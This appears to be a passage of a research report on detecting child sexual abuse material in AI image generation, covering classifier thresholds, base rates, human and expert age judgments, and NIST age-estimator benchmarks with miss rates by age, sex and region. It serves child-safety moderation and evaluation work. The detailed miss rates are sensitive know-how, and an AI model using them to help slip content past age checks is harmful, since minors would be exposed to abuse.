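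gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, but OpenAI uses a similar idea for pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes a multimodal model, meaning one that takes both text and images, which OpenAI trained to reason about content policies and uses to check prompts, uploads and finished images.

This flexibility is useful because laws differ so much. A policy can require the model to go by apparent age and ignore the stated age, to treat doubtful cases as minors, or to follow a separate rule for stylized images. OpenAI recommends the approach for nuanced subjects and for developers with too few examples to train a good classifier, and both conditions apply here. But the policy only determines what happens after the model has estimated an age, so clear instructions will not help if the model can't tell whether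 a face looks 17 or 19.

Creţu and colleagues tested LLaVA, a general model that answers questions about pictures, alongside specialised age estimators by asking it whether an image contained a child. Among the detectors that used only the image, LLaVA detected the most children on one test set and Amazon's face-based estimator detected the most on the other. A general model can therefore compete with specialised estimators at detecting children in ordinary pictures, but neither test set was designed to test sexual images or people who look about 18.

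| | Pipeline | CSAM classifier | Policy-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Faces with ages; adult pornography and non-sexual pictures | Confirmed CSAM, plus other pictures for contrast | General text and images, plus practice in applying policies |
| What it returns | An age for each face and a sexual-content score | A score for each category | A decision with reasons |
| How to make it stricter | Raise the age threshold | Lower the score threshold | Rewrite the policy |
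| Can people without access to CSAM build it? | Yes | No | Yes |

Companies can use several of these checks at once. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists CSAM classifiers and a policy-reasoning monitor among the checks on finished videos. If a service blocks a video whenever either check flags it, both recall and the number of false positives rise. On one test set in Creţu and colleagues' study, the best image-only detector caught 88% of images with children and wrongly flagged 11% of images without them. The best detector that also used captions caught 94% but wrongly flagged 35%.

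### Building and testing without the real material

Researchers without lawful access to CSAM use proxies, which are lawful images that resemble it in some relevant way. For a pipeline, they train the age estimator on ordinary photographs and the sexual-content classifier on adult pornography, and hope that both still work on images that combine the two subjects.

Gaul and colleagues merged six public image sets as proxies for age, including police mugshots and photographs of celebrities. Children under 15 are scarce in these sets, so the researchers showed the network a balanced mix of ages during training. This makes better use of the few pictures of children but doesn't add new ones. A network trained to estimate age from mugshots and portraits may also do worse on sexual images, where the pose, lighting and camera angle are often different.

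Testing is an even bigger problem. Morais and colleagues had no CSAM to test on, so every picture their pipeline flagged was a false positive, and they could not measure recall. They adjusted the system to reduce false positives, but a system can do that just by flagging fewer pictures, and without measuring recall they could not tell how many more minors it would then miss.

Their paper gives opposite reasons for setting the age threshold at 20. In one place it says the aim was to limit false positives, and in another it says that avoiding false negatives came first. Only the second reason makes sense, because raising the threshold from 18 to 20 catches more minors but also flags more adults.

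Gutfeter and colleagues tested their models on real illegal images through Dyżurnet, a Polish hotline authorised to handle such images. They sent the models to the hotline, which ran them on an isolated server and returned overall results. The researchers never saw the images, so they couldn't look at the ones the models got wrong or check doubtful labels.

This arrangement did let them test how well adult pornography works as a proxy for CSAM. They gave some models preliminary training on adult pornography, ordinary photographs or both, and then trained them on the hotline's images. Preliminary training on adult pornography alone made the model less accurate at recognising sexual content in those images, while training on both gave the highest accuracy, about 90%. So adult pornography probably differs from CSAM in ways that affect a classifier, and a system that performs well on one may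 do worse on the other.

### Moving the age threshold

A hypothetical example shows what happens when a service changes its threshold. Suppose an age estimator guesses too high as often as too low, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 years. Here "a 17-year-old" means someone whose apparent age is 17.

With a threshold of 18, the service flags anyone whose estimated age is below 18. The estimator is right on average, but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years. It underestimates a 20-year-old's age by more than two years, and so flags the image, 31% of the time. It overestimates a 17-year-old's age by at least one year, and so lets the image pass, 40% of the time.

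The usual remedy is an age buffer, a threshold set above 18. This table shows the share of people the service would flag at three thresholds.

| Apparent age | Threshold 18 | Threshold 21 | Threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 77% | 93% | 99% |
| 17 | 60% | 84% | 98% |
| 20 | 31% | 60% | 89% |
| 22 | 16% | 40% | 77% |
| 25 | 4% | 16% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 11% |

With the threshold set at 25, the service misses 2% of 17-year-olds but flags 77% of 22-year-olds and half of 25-year-olds. Raising the threshold moves most of the mistakes from minors to young adults without making the estimator better at telling 17 from 22.

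The overall false positive rate depends heavily on what users ask for. If half of the adults in a service's sexual images look 22 and half look 30, a threshold of 25 flags about 44% of them. If they all look 30, it flags 11%. Two companies with the same estimator and age buffer could therefore report very different false positive rates.

A standard deviation of 4 years may also be too low near 18. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) reports an average error of 5.8 years for people aged 17 and 18. If those errors were unbiased and followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 7.3 years, and a threshold of 25 would miss 14% of 17-year-olds instead of 2%. But the estimates were probably biased upward, because the system initially estimated that 59% of people in this age group were 20 or over. An estimator that tends to overestimate age will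 miss more minors than the table suggests.

### Weighing one mistake against the other

Choosing a threshold means deciding how bad each mistake is. Let P be the probability that an image shows a minor, given everything the classifier has found. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative and C_FP the cost of a false positive. Passing the image has an expected cost of P × C_FN. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_FP. Flagging is the better choice when

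P × C_FN > (1 − P) × C_FP

and rearranging this gives the rule: flag when P exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If letting through one sexual image of a minor is 100 times as bad as blocking one image of an adult, the service should flag an image when P exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. It should therefore block a picture even if it is 98% likely to show an adult. At a ratio of 10 to 1 the cut-off rises to 9%, and at 1,000 to 1 it falls to 0.1%. Choosing the ratio is a moral judgement, so testing cannot determine it.

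The harm from a false positive also depends on what happens next. Gaul and colleagues argue for running police systems at very high recall, such as 99%, because a false positive only means that an officer looks at a picture and sees that the software was wrong. An image generator may block pictures automatically, without human review. The user then loses a lawful picture, and perhaps access to an account, so a company can't simply weigh false positives against missed detections the way the police do.

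A classifier's score can be very different from P. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of images of minors and adults, and gives a picture a score of 0.9. If the score is accurate for that mix, images of minors are 9 times as likely as images of adults to get it. Now suppose that only 1 in 1,000 of the service's sexual images shows a minor. The odds that the picture shows a minor are 1 to 999 before it is scored and 9 to 999 afterwards, so P is about 0.9%. That is just below the 1% cut-off, so the picture should pass despite its score of 0.9.

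### How rarity lowers precision

When the base rate is well below 1%, precision can fall close to zero even if recall is high. For example, a service might check 100,000 sexual images, 100 of which show minors, using a classifier with 97% recall. The table compares two possible false positive rates (the share of images of adults that the classifier wrongly flags).

| False positive rate | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Precision |
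|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97 | 19,980 | 0.5% |
| 2.6% | 97 | 2,597 | 3.6% |

Cutting the false positive rate to about an eighth raises precision roughly sevenfold, but about 96 of every 100 flagged images still show only adults. The 72% precision that reviewers at fal found for OpenAI's classifier would be very hard to reach under these conditions, because a classifier with 97% recall would have to wrongly flag no more than about 4 in 10,000 images of adults. However, the 72% figure covered only high-confidence flags, and nobody has said how common CSAM was among the images fal checked.

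Creţu and colleagues' tests show the same effect with a real detector. On a set where 11.9% of the pictures contained children, their best method caught 92.4% of those pictures and wrongly flagged 13.3% of the rest, for a precision of 48.5%. If only 1 picture in 1,000 had contained a child, the same recall and false positive rate would have given a precision of about 0.7%. Pictures of children often make up a far larger share of test sets than of the sexual images a service would see, so precision measured on test sets can be much higher than the service would get.

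Weighing the two kinds of error against each other helps show when low precision is acceptable. If missing an image of a minor is 100 times as bad as wrongly blocking an image of an adult, catching 97 images of minors justifies up to 9,700 wrongly blocked images of adults. By this measure, the classifier that wrongly blocks 2,597 is clearly worthwhile, but the one that wrongly blocks 19,980 does more harm than good. Given the law, a company could hardly respond by switching off its checks, so it would have to find a better classifier or conclude that a false negative is much more than 100 times as bad as a false positive.

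### Why blocking, review and reporting need different thresholds

The same score can lead to several actions. OpenAI's guide for developers suggests using moderation results to block content, send it to human reviewers or intervene on an account, and tells developers to prepare to report CSAM to the authorities. A mistake has different consequences for each action, so a rule that sets thresholds by those consequences gives each action its own threshold.

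Blocking a lawful picture does the user little harm if nothing else follows, since the generator can produce another one. If letting through a picture of an apparent minor is 100 times as bad as blocking a lawful one, a service would block at a probability of 1%. Review has greater downsides, because it takes staff time and may expose someone to CSAM. It also does less good once the service has blocked the picture, since nobody has received it. If failing to review a real case is 10 times as bad as reviewing a lawful picture, the threshold for review is 9%.

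A wrongful report can send the police to an innocent person's home. If that is as bad as failing to report a real offender, the threshold for reporting is 50%, and if it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. These ratios are again only illustrations, and reporting duties vary by country, but a single threshold for all three actions would be hard to defend. In the example with 3.6% precision, a service that reported everything it blocked would send the authorities about 2,700 images, of which nearly 2,600 showed only adults.

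A classifier's score often determines which images people review first. Google's Content Safety API, a classifier that other companies can use, gives each image a review priority, and a higher priority means the image is more likely to be CSAM. OpenAI's new classifier produces risk scores for the same purpose. OpenAI stresses that people must still review the results, according to UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*.

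Human review is especially important when a service counts flags against an account. Several flags may be little stronger as evidence than one, because they often repeat the same mistake. If a user generated 50 sexual pictures of a character who looks 22, the service would flag about 8 of them at a threshold of 18 and about 39 at a threshold of 25, given the error rates in the table of thresholds. Suspending accounts after a fixed number of flags would therefore catch people who generate a lot of lawful adult content along with people who are trying to make CSAM.

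## How well people judge age from sexual images

Services rely on human reviewers to catch a classifier's mistakes, and many classifiers learn from ages that people guessed. Both practices assume that people can tell from a picture whether someone is under 18. The experiments suggest that people can do this for young children, but not for people who have finished puberty.

### Adults whom most judges took for minors

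Cattaneo, Ritz Timme and colleagues (2009), in *The difficult issue of age assessment on pedo-pornographic material*, tested whether experts could judge the age of sexually mature people. They showed photographs of 11 adult women from legal pornographic websites to 25 medical specialists and 26 lay people in Italy and Germany. Any answer of "under 18" was therefore a false positive. The table gives the false positive rates from a systematic review by Oliván-Gonzalvo, Sánchez-Quiroz and de la Parte-Serna (2021), *Use of Tanner stages to estimate chronological age in alleged child pornography*.

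| Judges | Italy | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic pathologists | 31% | 49% |
| Paediatricians | 73% | 95% |
| Gynaecologists | 69% | 91% |
| Lay people | 50% | 76% |

Weighted by the number of judges in each group, the rate is 63% for both specialists and lay people. Forensic pathologists did best, but perhaps only because they tended to guess older. The set contained no minors, so someone who answered "adult" every time would have had a perfect score.

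Arlan Rosenbloom, an American specialist in children's hormones and growth, ran a similar test in 2013 with pictures that were harder to judge. He showed 16 fellow specialists 10 images of adult women from legal sites that promoted youthful looks. According to Oliván-Gonzalvo and colleagues, 69% of the 160 estimates put the woman under 18. A classifier trained on these doctors' answers would learn to flag most such women as minors, and it would score well on any test that treated the same answers as correct.

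These are error rates for youthful-looking adults, and they would be much lower for adults in general. With ordinary photographs, people can instead overestimate age. In *Chronic and immediate refined carbohydrate consumption and facial attractiveness*, 77 volunteers in Montpellier guessed adults' ages from pictures of their faces and were 2.4 years too high on average. If the same bias applied to teenagers, a typical 17-year-old would be judged to be about 19.

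Cattaneo's and Rosenbloom's experiments included no minors, so they show how often experts mistake adults for minors but not how often experts mistake minors for adults.

### Why Tanner stages do not give an age

The specialists might have been expected to do better, since doctors have a standard scale for physical maturity called the Tanner stages. It divides puberty into five stages, from 1 (before puberty) to 5 (fully mature). A doctor examines a patient whose age is known and uses the stage to see whether puberty is early or late.

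Expert witnesses in American prosecutions had been using the Tanner scale to infer age from the stage they saw in a picture. Rosenbloom and Tanner objected in a 1998 letter to *Pediatrics*, *Misuse of Tanner Puberty Stages to Estimate Chronologic Age*, calling this a "wholly illegitimate use" of the scale. No equation converts a stage into an age, and even if one existed, errors in judging the stage would carry over into the age estimate. Judging the stage from a photograph instead of a clinical examination adds an error of unknown size.

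No such equation exists because people reach the same stage at very different ages. Oliván-Gonzalvo and colleagues report that about 10% of Chinese girls reach stage 2 before they are 8, while 2.5% of girls in a group of Asian populations have not reached it at 13.7. The original research on girls, Marshall and Tanner's 1969 study, also had a narrow base. It followed 192 white British girls in a children's home, and a single observer rated all of them.

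The last Tanner stages cause the most trouble for judgments near 18. Witnesses often testified that stage 4 breast development meant a person was under 18, but some women remain at stage 4 as adults. In Rosenbloom, Rohrs and colleagues' *Tanner stage 4 breast development in adults* (2012), four specialists rated pictures of 547 adult women from *Playboy*. All four chose stage 4 for 3.1% of the pictures, three did so for another 6.6%, and the panel split evenly on 7.1%. A court that heard from only one examiner could have been told that as many as 26.5% of these women were at stage 4.

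In a 1999 reply to Tanner's letter, a physician named Kutz argued that many laws only require a person to look like a minor, and that physical maturity is a reasonable part of that judgment, though it calls for great care from stage 3 upwards. This argument is stronger for generated people, who have no chronological age for a doctor to get wrong. But if the legal question is how old someone looks to an ordinary viewer, it is hard to see why a doctor's opinion should count for more than anyone else's.

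Oliván-Gonzalvo and colleagues conclude that stages 1 and 2 can support a finding that someone is under 18, but not a specific age. They found the method ineffective for stages 3 to 5, which include nearly everyone whose age is in real doubt.

### Judging from the face

Most experts still rely on sexual characteristics despite these problems, according to *Towards a method for determining age ranges from faces of juveniles*. Faces may be a better guide. *The juvenile face as a suitable age indicator in child pornography cases* (Ratnayake, Obertová and colleagues, 2014) tested age estimates from non-sexual, front-facing photographs of 50 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. Experts were wrong by 1.63 years on average, and a computer program by 1.47. The researchers considered these estimates reasonably accurate up to age 18.

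The narrow age range makes these errors look smaller than they would be in practice. If the ages were evenly spread, someone who guessed 14.5 for every picture would be wrong by only 2.5 years on average. An average error of 1.63 years is still large for anyone close to 18. If the experts' errors were unbiased and followed a bell curve, they would have judged roughly 31% of 17-year-olds to be 18 or over, and roughly 31% of 19-year-olds to be under 18. The experts also worked under much easier conditions than a sexual image usually offers.

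Ferguson and Wilkinson found that people judged the ages of young faces poorly, whatever the judges' own age, sex or occupation, according to *Improving Borderline Adulthood Facial Age Estimation through Ensemble Learning* (Anda, Lillis and colleagues, 2019). In *Can facial proportions taken from images be of use for ageing*, Cattaneo, Obertovà and colleagues measured faces instead of judging them by eye. Their measurements put 60.3% of people from three countries in the right age group, and between 69% and 81% when they analysed each country separately. The improvement may be because facial proportions change with age differently in different populations, though small samples can also produce such a gain.

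People also differ in how much of a face they need to see to tell a child from an adult. In *Diagnostic Features for Human Categorisation of Adult and Child Faces* (2021), Faghel-Soubeyrand, Kloess and colleagues showed 16 people, nine of them police analysts, partial reconstructions of 12 faces and asked whether each was a child or an adult. The program adjusted how much of the face it showed to keep each person right about 75% of the time, so the design fixed the error rate at about 25%. To reach that level, the best person needed about 157 fragments of the image and the worst about 444.

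### How far analysts agree with each other

Police analysts judge the ages of victims in real CSAM, but they usually don't know the victims' actual ages. Studies of their work can therefore measure only how much the analysts agree with each other, even though they could all be wrong.

In *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material* (Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2021), five analysts at a British police force separately estimated the ages of children in 100 images from closed cases. The highest and lowest estimates for an image were typically four to five years apart, and in one case 14. Some analysts consistently guessed older than others; one analyst's estimates averaged 4.1 years and another's 7.7. Few of these differences mattered legally, because no analyst put any of the children above 16. The analysts agreed almost perfectly, however,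 on how severe the abuse was.

In interviews, the analysts described people who look between 16 and 20 as "borderline". One found it hard to judge anyone aged about 15 or older, and said analysts must also be satisfied that a jury would see a child. That caution probably keeps many older teenagers out of the confirmed CSAM used to train classifiers. The analysts were also less confident about boys and children who were not white. One thought this was because most of the victims they see are white girls.

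An earlier study shows that high agreement can hide disagreement about the hard cases. In *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017), four police employees and a researcher sorted images from one offender's collection into illegal and not illegal. Any two of them agreed on 87% to 95% of the images they had both seen, but most of those were images neither had marked as illegal. Of the images at least one had marked as illegal, both had marked only 30% to 60%.

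A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each had assigned their "illegal" labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The pair who agreed on 87% of images would have agreed on about 78.7% by chance, because both marked so few as illegal. Their kappa was therefore (0.87 − 0.787) / (1 − 0.787), or 0.39. The other pairs scored between 0.41 and 0.73.

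These figures combine disagreements about age and about whether an image was indecent, but age clearly accounted for much of the disagreement. The researchers later discussed a selection of images with the four police employees. Children who had not reached puberty appeared in 17 of the 20 images that all five coders had marked as illegal, but clearly appeared in only 9 of the 36 that had divided the coders.

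Factors other than appearance also affected the coders' answers. One coder said she had marked some borderline images as illegal just in case and might have judged them differently on another day. File names and website names that suggested youth also influenced the coders, so some labels meant to record apparent age partly recorded stated age. Grübl and Lallie (2022), in *Applying Artificial Intelligence for Age Estimation in Digital Forensic Investigations*, add that distress and the wish to save a child can bias an investigator's judgment.

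### Why two annotators could agree almost perfectly

These results seem to conflict with those from the Image-Caption Children in the Wild dataset. Kireev and colleagues' two annotators agreed that 1,675 pictures showed a child and 8,262 did not, and were left disagreeing about only 63. The paper reports a kappa of about 0.98 and concludes that the task depends only weakly on the annotator's opinion.

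That kappa measures agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences. The formula gives 0.98 for the 63 disagreements that remained among 10,000 pictures, so agreement before discussion must have been lower. Some of the resolved differences were oversights, such as missing a child in the background, and it was reasonable to correct those. But the paper does not report how often the annotators initially disagreed about someone's age.

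The more important reason is that most of the pictures were easy. They were a random selection of web pictures that contained people, and few such pictures show anyone close to 18. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of them did, and that those 200 included all 63 unresolved pictures. The annotators would then have agreed on 68.5% of the 200. If each had judged that half of these pictures showed a child, they would have agreed on 50% by chance, so kappa for the 200 would be only 0.37, while kappa for the whole set would still be 0.98.

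Leaving out the 63 disputed pictures does not remove all the doubtful ones either. If half of all viewers would call someone a child, two annotators working separately have a 50% chance of agreeing. So for every evenly split picture the annotators disagree on, another will, on average, get a unanimous label by chance.

### What "ground truth" can mean near 18

Researchers use "ground truth" to mean the correct answers that they score a classifier against. For a real person, the correct answer can be based on a birth date, and a program can then judge age better than people do. The program that Ratnayake and colleagues tested did so by a small margin. A generated person has no birth date, so the ground truth can only be how old the person looks to viewers.

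For an age-ambiguous image, the most defensible ground truth is the share of viewers who would say the person is under 18. If that share is 55%, a classifier that outputs only "minor" or "adult" can match the judgment of at most 55% of viewers. A test that treats the majority view as the truth would mark "minor" correct and "adult" wrong, though almost as many viewers would have said "adult". Checking whether the classifier's probability for "minor" is close to 55% would be more informative.

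Measuring that share precisely takes many more viewers than most datasets use. In the APPA-REAL database, about 38 people guessed the age of the person in each image. With that many viewers, the margin of error for an image that splits them evenly is about 16 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 385 viewers.

Age judgments also depend on who the viewers are. For the same 11 women, Italian lay people answered "under 18" 50% of the time and German lay people 76% of the time. Each country had only 13 lay participants, so chance may explain part of the gap. But if groups of viewers do differ this much, an error rate for age-ambiguous images means little unless the developer says whose judgments it used.

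Even if a service knew exactly what share of viewers see a minor in an image, it would still have to decide how large that share must be to treat the image as showing one. The laws described earlier set no percentage, so the threshold could be half of viewers or one in ten. If 30% of viewers see a minor, blocking the image is a false positive at the 50% threshold but a correct decision at the 10% threshold.

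## What benchmark tests show about age estimators

A benchmark is a fixed set of images with known answers, which lets researchers score many programs in the same way. If the images are photographs of real people, the answers can come from birth dates, so nobody has to decide how many viewers must think someone looks like a minor before the image is labeled that way. But such a test measures how well a program estimates chronological age, and a program could do that well and still disagree with most viewers about how old someone looks.

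### NIST's tests on millions of photographs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest tests of age estimators. Its photographs come from visa applications in Mexico, American police mugshots, interviews at US immigration offices, and border crossings. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST compares each estimate with the person's recorded age.

The latest results, from 6 November 2026, cover up to 61 algorithms. On about 6.2 million visa photographs, the best algorithm for teenagers aged 13 to 17 was wrong by 1.45 years on average, according to Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*. The best for children aged 12 and under was wrong by 0.91 years, and the best for adults aged 18 to 64 by 2.6 years. Each of these three algorithms came from a different company.

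Even an estimator this accurate could not work with a threshold of 18. With an average error of 1.45 years, it would estimate about 29% of 17-year-olds to be 18 or over, if its errors were unbiased and followed a bell curve.

An estimator's accuracy at one age is also a poor guide to its accuracy at another. Innovatrics rose from 24th to first for teenagers with its latest version, yet its results for adults barely changed. Shufti's new version improved for people aged 65 and over, but its average error for children rose from 2.9 years to 11.9. A service that relies on a supplier's estimator would therefore need to test every new version on teenagers, regardless of how its overall accuracy has changed.

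### How many minors pass at a threshold of 25

British shops that sell alcohol commonly ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. NIST tests age estimators with the same buffer, counting how many people under 18 an algorithm estimates to be at least 25. It calls these errors false positives because passing the check is the positive result, but they are false negatives for a classifier that looks for minors.

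On the border photographs in the November results, Intellicheck's algorithm had the lowest rates, missing 0.2% of boys and 0.3% of girls. Shufti's missed 13.8% of girls. Biometric Update found that only one of the 61 algorithms, Idemia's idemia-003, stayed below 1% for both sexes and every type of photograph tested, both at this threshold and at a threshold of 28 for a legal age of 21.

An overall rate for minors makes age estimators look more accurate than they are for 17-year-olds, because younger teenagers are much easier to catch. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, with updates to August 2025) gives results for each year of age. The table shows how often five of the 33 algorithms it tested judged people of each age to be 25 or over from immigration interview photographs.

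| Algorithm | Age 14 | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idemia-002 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| regula-000 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| yoti-003 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| cvut-001 | 5.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% | 17.3% | 30.4% |
| hzailu-001 | 24.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

The best of the 33 algorithms missed 1.9% of 17-year-olds, the median missed 7.8% and the worst missed just over half. An overall miss rate for minors therefore depends heavily on how many 17-year-olds the test includes.

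AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested the age-check model AgeVerif and found that about 10% of minors passed, with age thresholds of 20 to 25 depending on the country. This looks worse than the leading algorithms in NIST's tests, but the result is hard to interpret because lower thresholds or an older group of minors could account for the difference.

Average error is also a poor guide to how many minors get through. Regula's algorithm had an average error of 2.2 years for people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration photographs. If its errors for 17-year-olds had the same average size and followed a bell curve centred on the true age, about 0.2% of 17-year-olds would appear to be 25 or over. The measured share was 2.4%, more than ten times as high. Either very large errors are more common than a bell curve implies, or the algorithm consistently overestimates some groups. Hanaoka and colleagues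 likewise call average error inappropriate for judging age checks, because it doesn't count large overestimates separately.

The hypothetical estimator used earlier to illustrate thresholds had errors with a standard deviation of 4 years. At a threshold of 25, it missed 2% of 17-year-olds and flagged 89% of 20-year-olds. Regula's measured figures are 2.4% and 88%, so the example is a fair description of one of the best algorithms of 2025 working on good photographs.

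Raising the threshold to 28 would cut Regula's misses among 17-year-olds to 0.5%, but the service would then flag 97% of 20-year-olds. Hanaoka and colleagues' overall measure of inconvenience to adults gives much lower figures because it weights every age from 18 to 71 equally, and only seven of those 54 ages are below 25. By that measure, Regula's algorithm turned back 12.6% of adults at a threshold of 25, while a perfect estimator would have turned back 13%.

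Almost all of the burden on adults therefore comes from the age buffer, so a more accurate algorithm would not remove that burden unless the service also lowered the threshold. A 20-year-old who is turned away in a shop can show identification, but there is no identification to check for a generated woman.

### Differences by sex and region of birth

Hanaoka and colleagues also compare people by sex and region of birth, which they use as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. This table shows how often four algorithms estimated 17-year-olds to be 25 or over.

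| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| regula-000 | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| innovatrics-001 | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| yoti-003 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2% | 0.6% |
| dermalog-001 | 13% | 14% | 31% | 10% | 7% | 4% |

Some of these figures have margins of error of several percentage points, but the largest gaps are far too big to be due to chance. Most algorithms missed more girls than boys. This is a serious weakness because one British police analyst interviewed by Kloess and colleagues said most of the victims they see are white girls.

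Different algorithms do worst on different groups. The older Innovatrics version missed East African girls far more often than any other group in the table, while Dermalog's did worst on Eastern European girls. A company would have to measure the errors of the algorithm it uses, because a standard adjustment for each group wouldn't correct for these differences.

Overestimating ages in a group hurts the minors but helps the young adults, who are flagged less often. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy*, an analysis of NIST's August 2026 results, reports that the algorithms on average wrongly put about 51% of 24-year-old women from Eastern Europe and about 70% of 24-year-old men from East Africa at 25 or over. A service with a threshold of 25 would therefore flag about half of the women but only about 30% of the men.

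These gaps are shrinking among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Innovatrics' latest version had the smallest gap in the November results. Its average overestimate was 2.0 years larger for the group whose ages it overestimated most than for the group whose ages it overestimated least. That is still roughly like using a threshold of 25 for one group and 23 for another.

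The direction of the bias can change too. In 2014, NIST found that algorithms tended to underestimate the ages of adult women and of Asians. On an image service, this would have meant more false positives for both groups.

### Youthful-looking adults and poor photographs

A program might estimate that a 22-year-old woman is 16 because she looks 16, or because the photograph is blurred and her head is turned away. A benchmark that uses birth dates counts both as the same error. For a generated woman, only the second is clearly an error, because an estimate of apparent age is correct if most viewers would also say 16.

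Hanaoka and colleagues tested age estimators on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself nearly every day since 2000. The six algorithms in the original evaluation all overestimated Kalina's age, usually by around five years. Their estimates also varied from day to day, although the pose and framing hardly changed. The researchers attributed this variation to factors such as lighting, clothing and hair, which should not affect an age estimate.

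The five-year error is harder to explain. Kalina may look old for his age, or the algorithms may respond to something that people ignore. Either way, the error persisted across many photographs. An adult whose age the algorithms underestimate as consistently would be flagged repeatedly, which is another reason not to treat repeated flags as independent evidence against a user.

Age estimators make larger errors on poor photographs. NIST's border pictures come from webcams, often with bad lighting or a turned head, while immigration officers take the interview photographs against a plain background. Hanaoka and colleagues compared the two sets, which cover the same demographic groups. For people aged 18 to 24, the average error of Regula's algorithm rose from 2.2 years on interview photographs to 2.6 on border ones. Yoti's rose from 3.3 to 4.3, and Jumio's from 3.4 to 5.6. Glasses increased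 the error for four of the six original algorithms. Talking, smiling and frowning changed the estimates in a one-minute phone video of one of the researchers.

A supplier's figures can also differ greatly from NIST's because of the kind of photograph used. Yoti reports that 0.04% of 14- to 17-year-olds pass at a threshold of 25 in tests on its own selfie images. In NIST's 2025 results, yoti-003 passed 0.8% of boys and 5.6% of girls in that age range. Yoti may have improved its model since then, but it also trains mainly on close-cropped selfies, which many sexual images don't resemble.

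### Finding children when the face may be hidden

NIST's photographs are all meant to show a face. The dataset that Kireev and colleagues built also includes people shown from behind, at a distance or only in part, as they may be in ordinary pictures. They tested three detectors on the 9,937 pictures whose labels their annotators agreed on: Amazon's face-based age estimator, a language model that read only the captions, and a combination that flagged a picture if either of the other two did. The combination did best, catching 75.3% of the pictures with children and wrongly flagging 8.2% of the rest.

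Amazon's estimator on its own missed 35.9% of the pictures with children. It found no face in 15.5% of all pictures with children, which accounts for over two-fifths of its misses, and changing the age threshold cannot help with those. Raising the threshold as far as possible increased recall to 84.5%, but the estimator then wrongly flagged 72.1% of the pictures without children.

Even the 84.5% probably includes some lucky correct answers. If a child's face is hidden but an adult's is visible, a high enough threshold will flag the picture because of the adult. The benchmark counts that as correct, even though the estimator never estimated the child's age.

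Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 methods on Kireev and colleagues' dataset and a new set of 2,000 pictures. The new pictures came from a collection limited to images in which software had detected a face. Amazon's estimator caught 86.1% of the pictures with children in the new set, compared with 64.1% in Kireev and colleagues' set. Hidden faces probably explain much of the gap, though the sets differ in other ways too.

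Methods that combined the image with its caption had the highest recall on both sets, but the best method differed between them. On the first set, it was LLaVA, the general model that answers questions about pictures, combined with a list of 556 words for children. This method had 93.9% recall with 35.0% false positives. On the second set, its recall was only 87.3%, while the best method reached 92.4% with 13.3% false positives. An obvious source of false positives for the LLaVA method was that it searched for the listed words inside other words, such as "brat" in "celebration".

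The second set has only 237 pictures of children, so its 92.4% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That margin is small compared with the effect of choosing easier pictures. Creţu and colleagues point to a test by Caetano and colleagues in which a model similar to LLaVA detected 99.0% of children, but that test left out fictional children and measured detection only on pictures whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family".

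The user's prompt is the closest thing a generated picture has to a caption. A prompt that mentions a child is good evidence that the picture may show one, but a prompt that asks for a 25-year-old is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because it gives only a stated age. Prompts may therefore improve recall less for generated pictures than captions do for pictures from the web.

### A better score without training on the hardest ages

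Gaul and colleagues concentrated on telling minors from adults by their faces. They compared models at the setting where each passed 1% of minors as adults, so recall was 99%. Their main measure was the F2 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) but gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

On a test set of about 39,000 images, their changes raised the score from 0.801 to 0.857. Recall stayed at 99%, so the whole gain came from precision, which by this formula rose from about 45% to 56%. The average error barely reflected this useful improvement, falling only from 4.18 years to 4.07.

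One of the changes was to leave ambiguous faces near 18 out of the training images. The F2 score can't show how well the model handles those faces, because it combines all ages. Suppose 17-year-olds make up 5% of the minors in a test. A model that missed a fifth of them, but no younger children, would miss only 1% of minors overall. A model that missed 1% at every age would have the same recall, but an adult-content service would much prefer it.

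The gain also held on a harder set of about 20,000 images with extreme poses, strong expressions or poor image quality, where the F2 score rose from 0.742 to 0.833 with recall still close to 99%. But 2,521 of the 2,914 images with extreme poses came from a database of children's faces. Those images can test whether a model misses children at odd angles, but not how often it mistakes adults at odd angles for children.

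Demographic gaps are also hard to study with these datasets because ethnicity and age are linked in them. The white children are mostly aged 6 to 9, and the Asian faces are mostly of people aged 18 to 30. A model that seemed more accurate on one ethnic group might just be more accurate on one age group.

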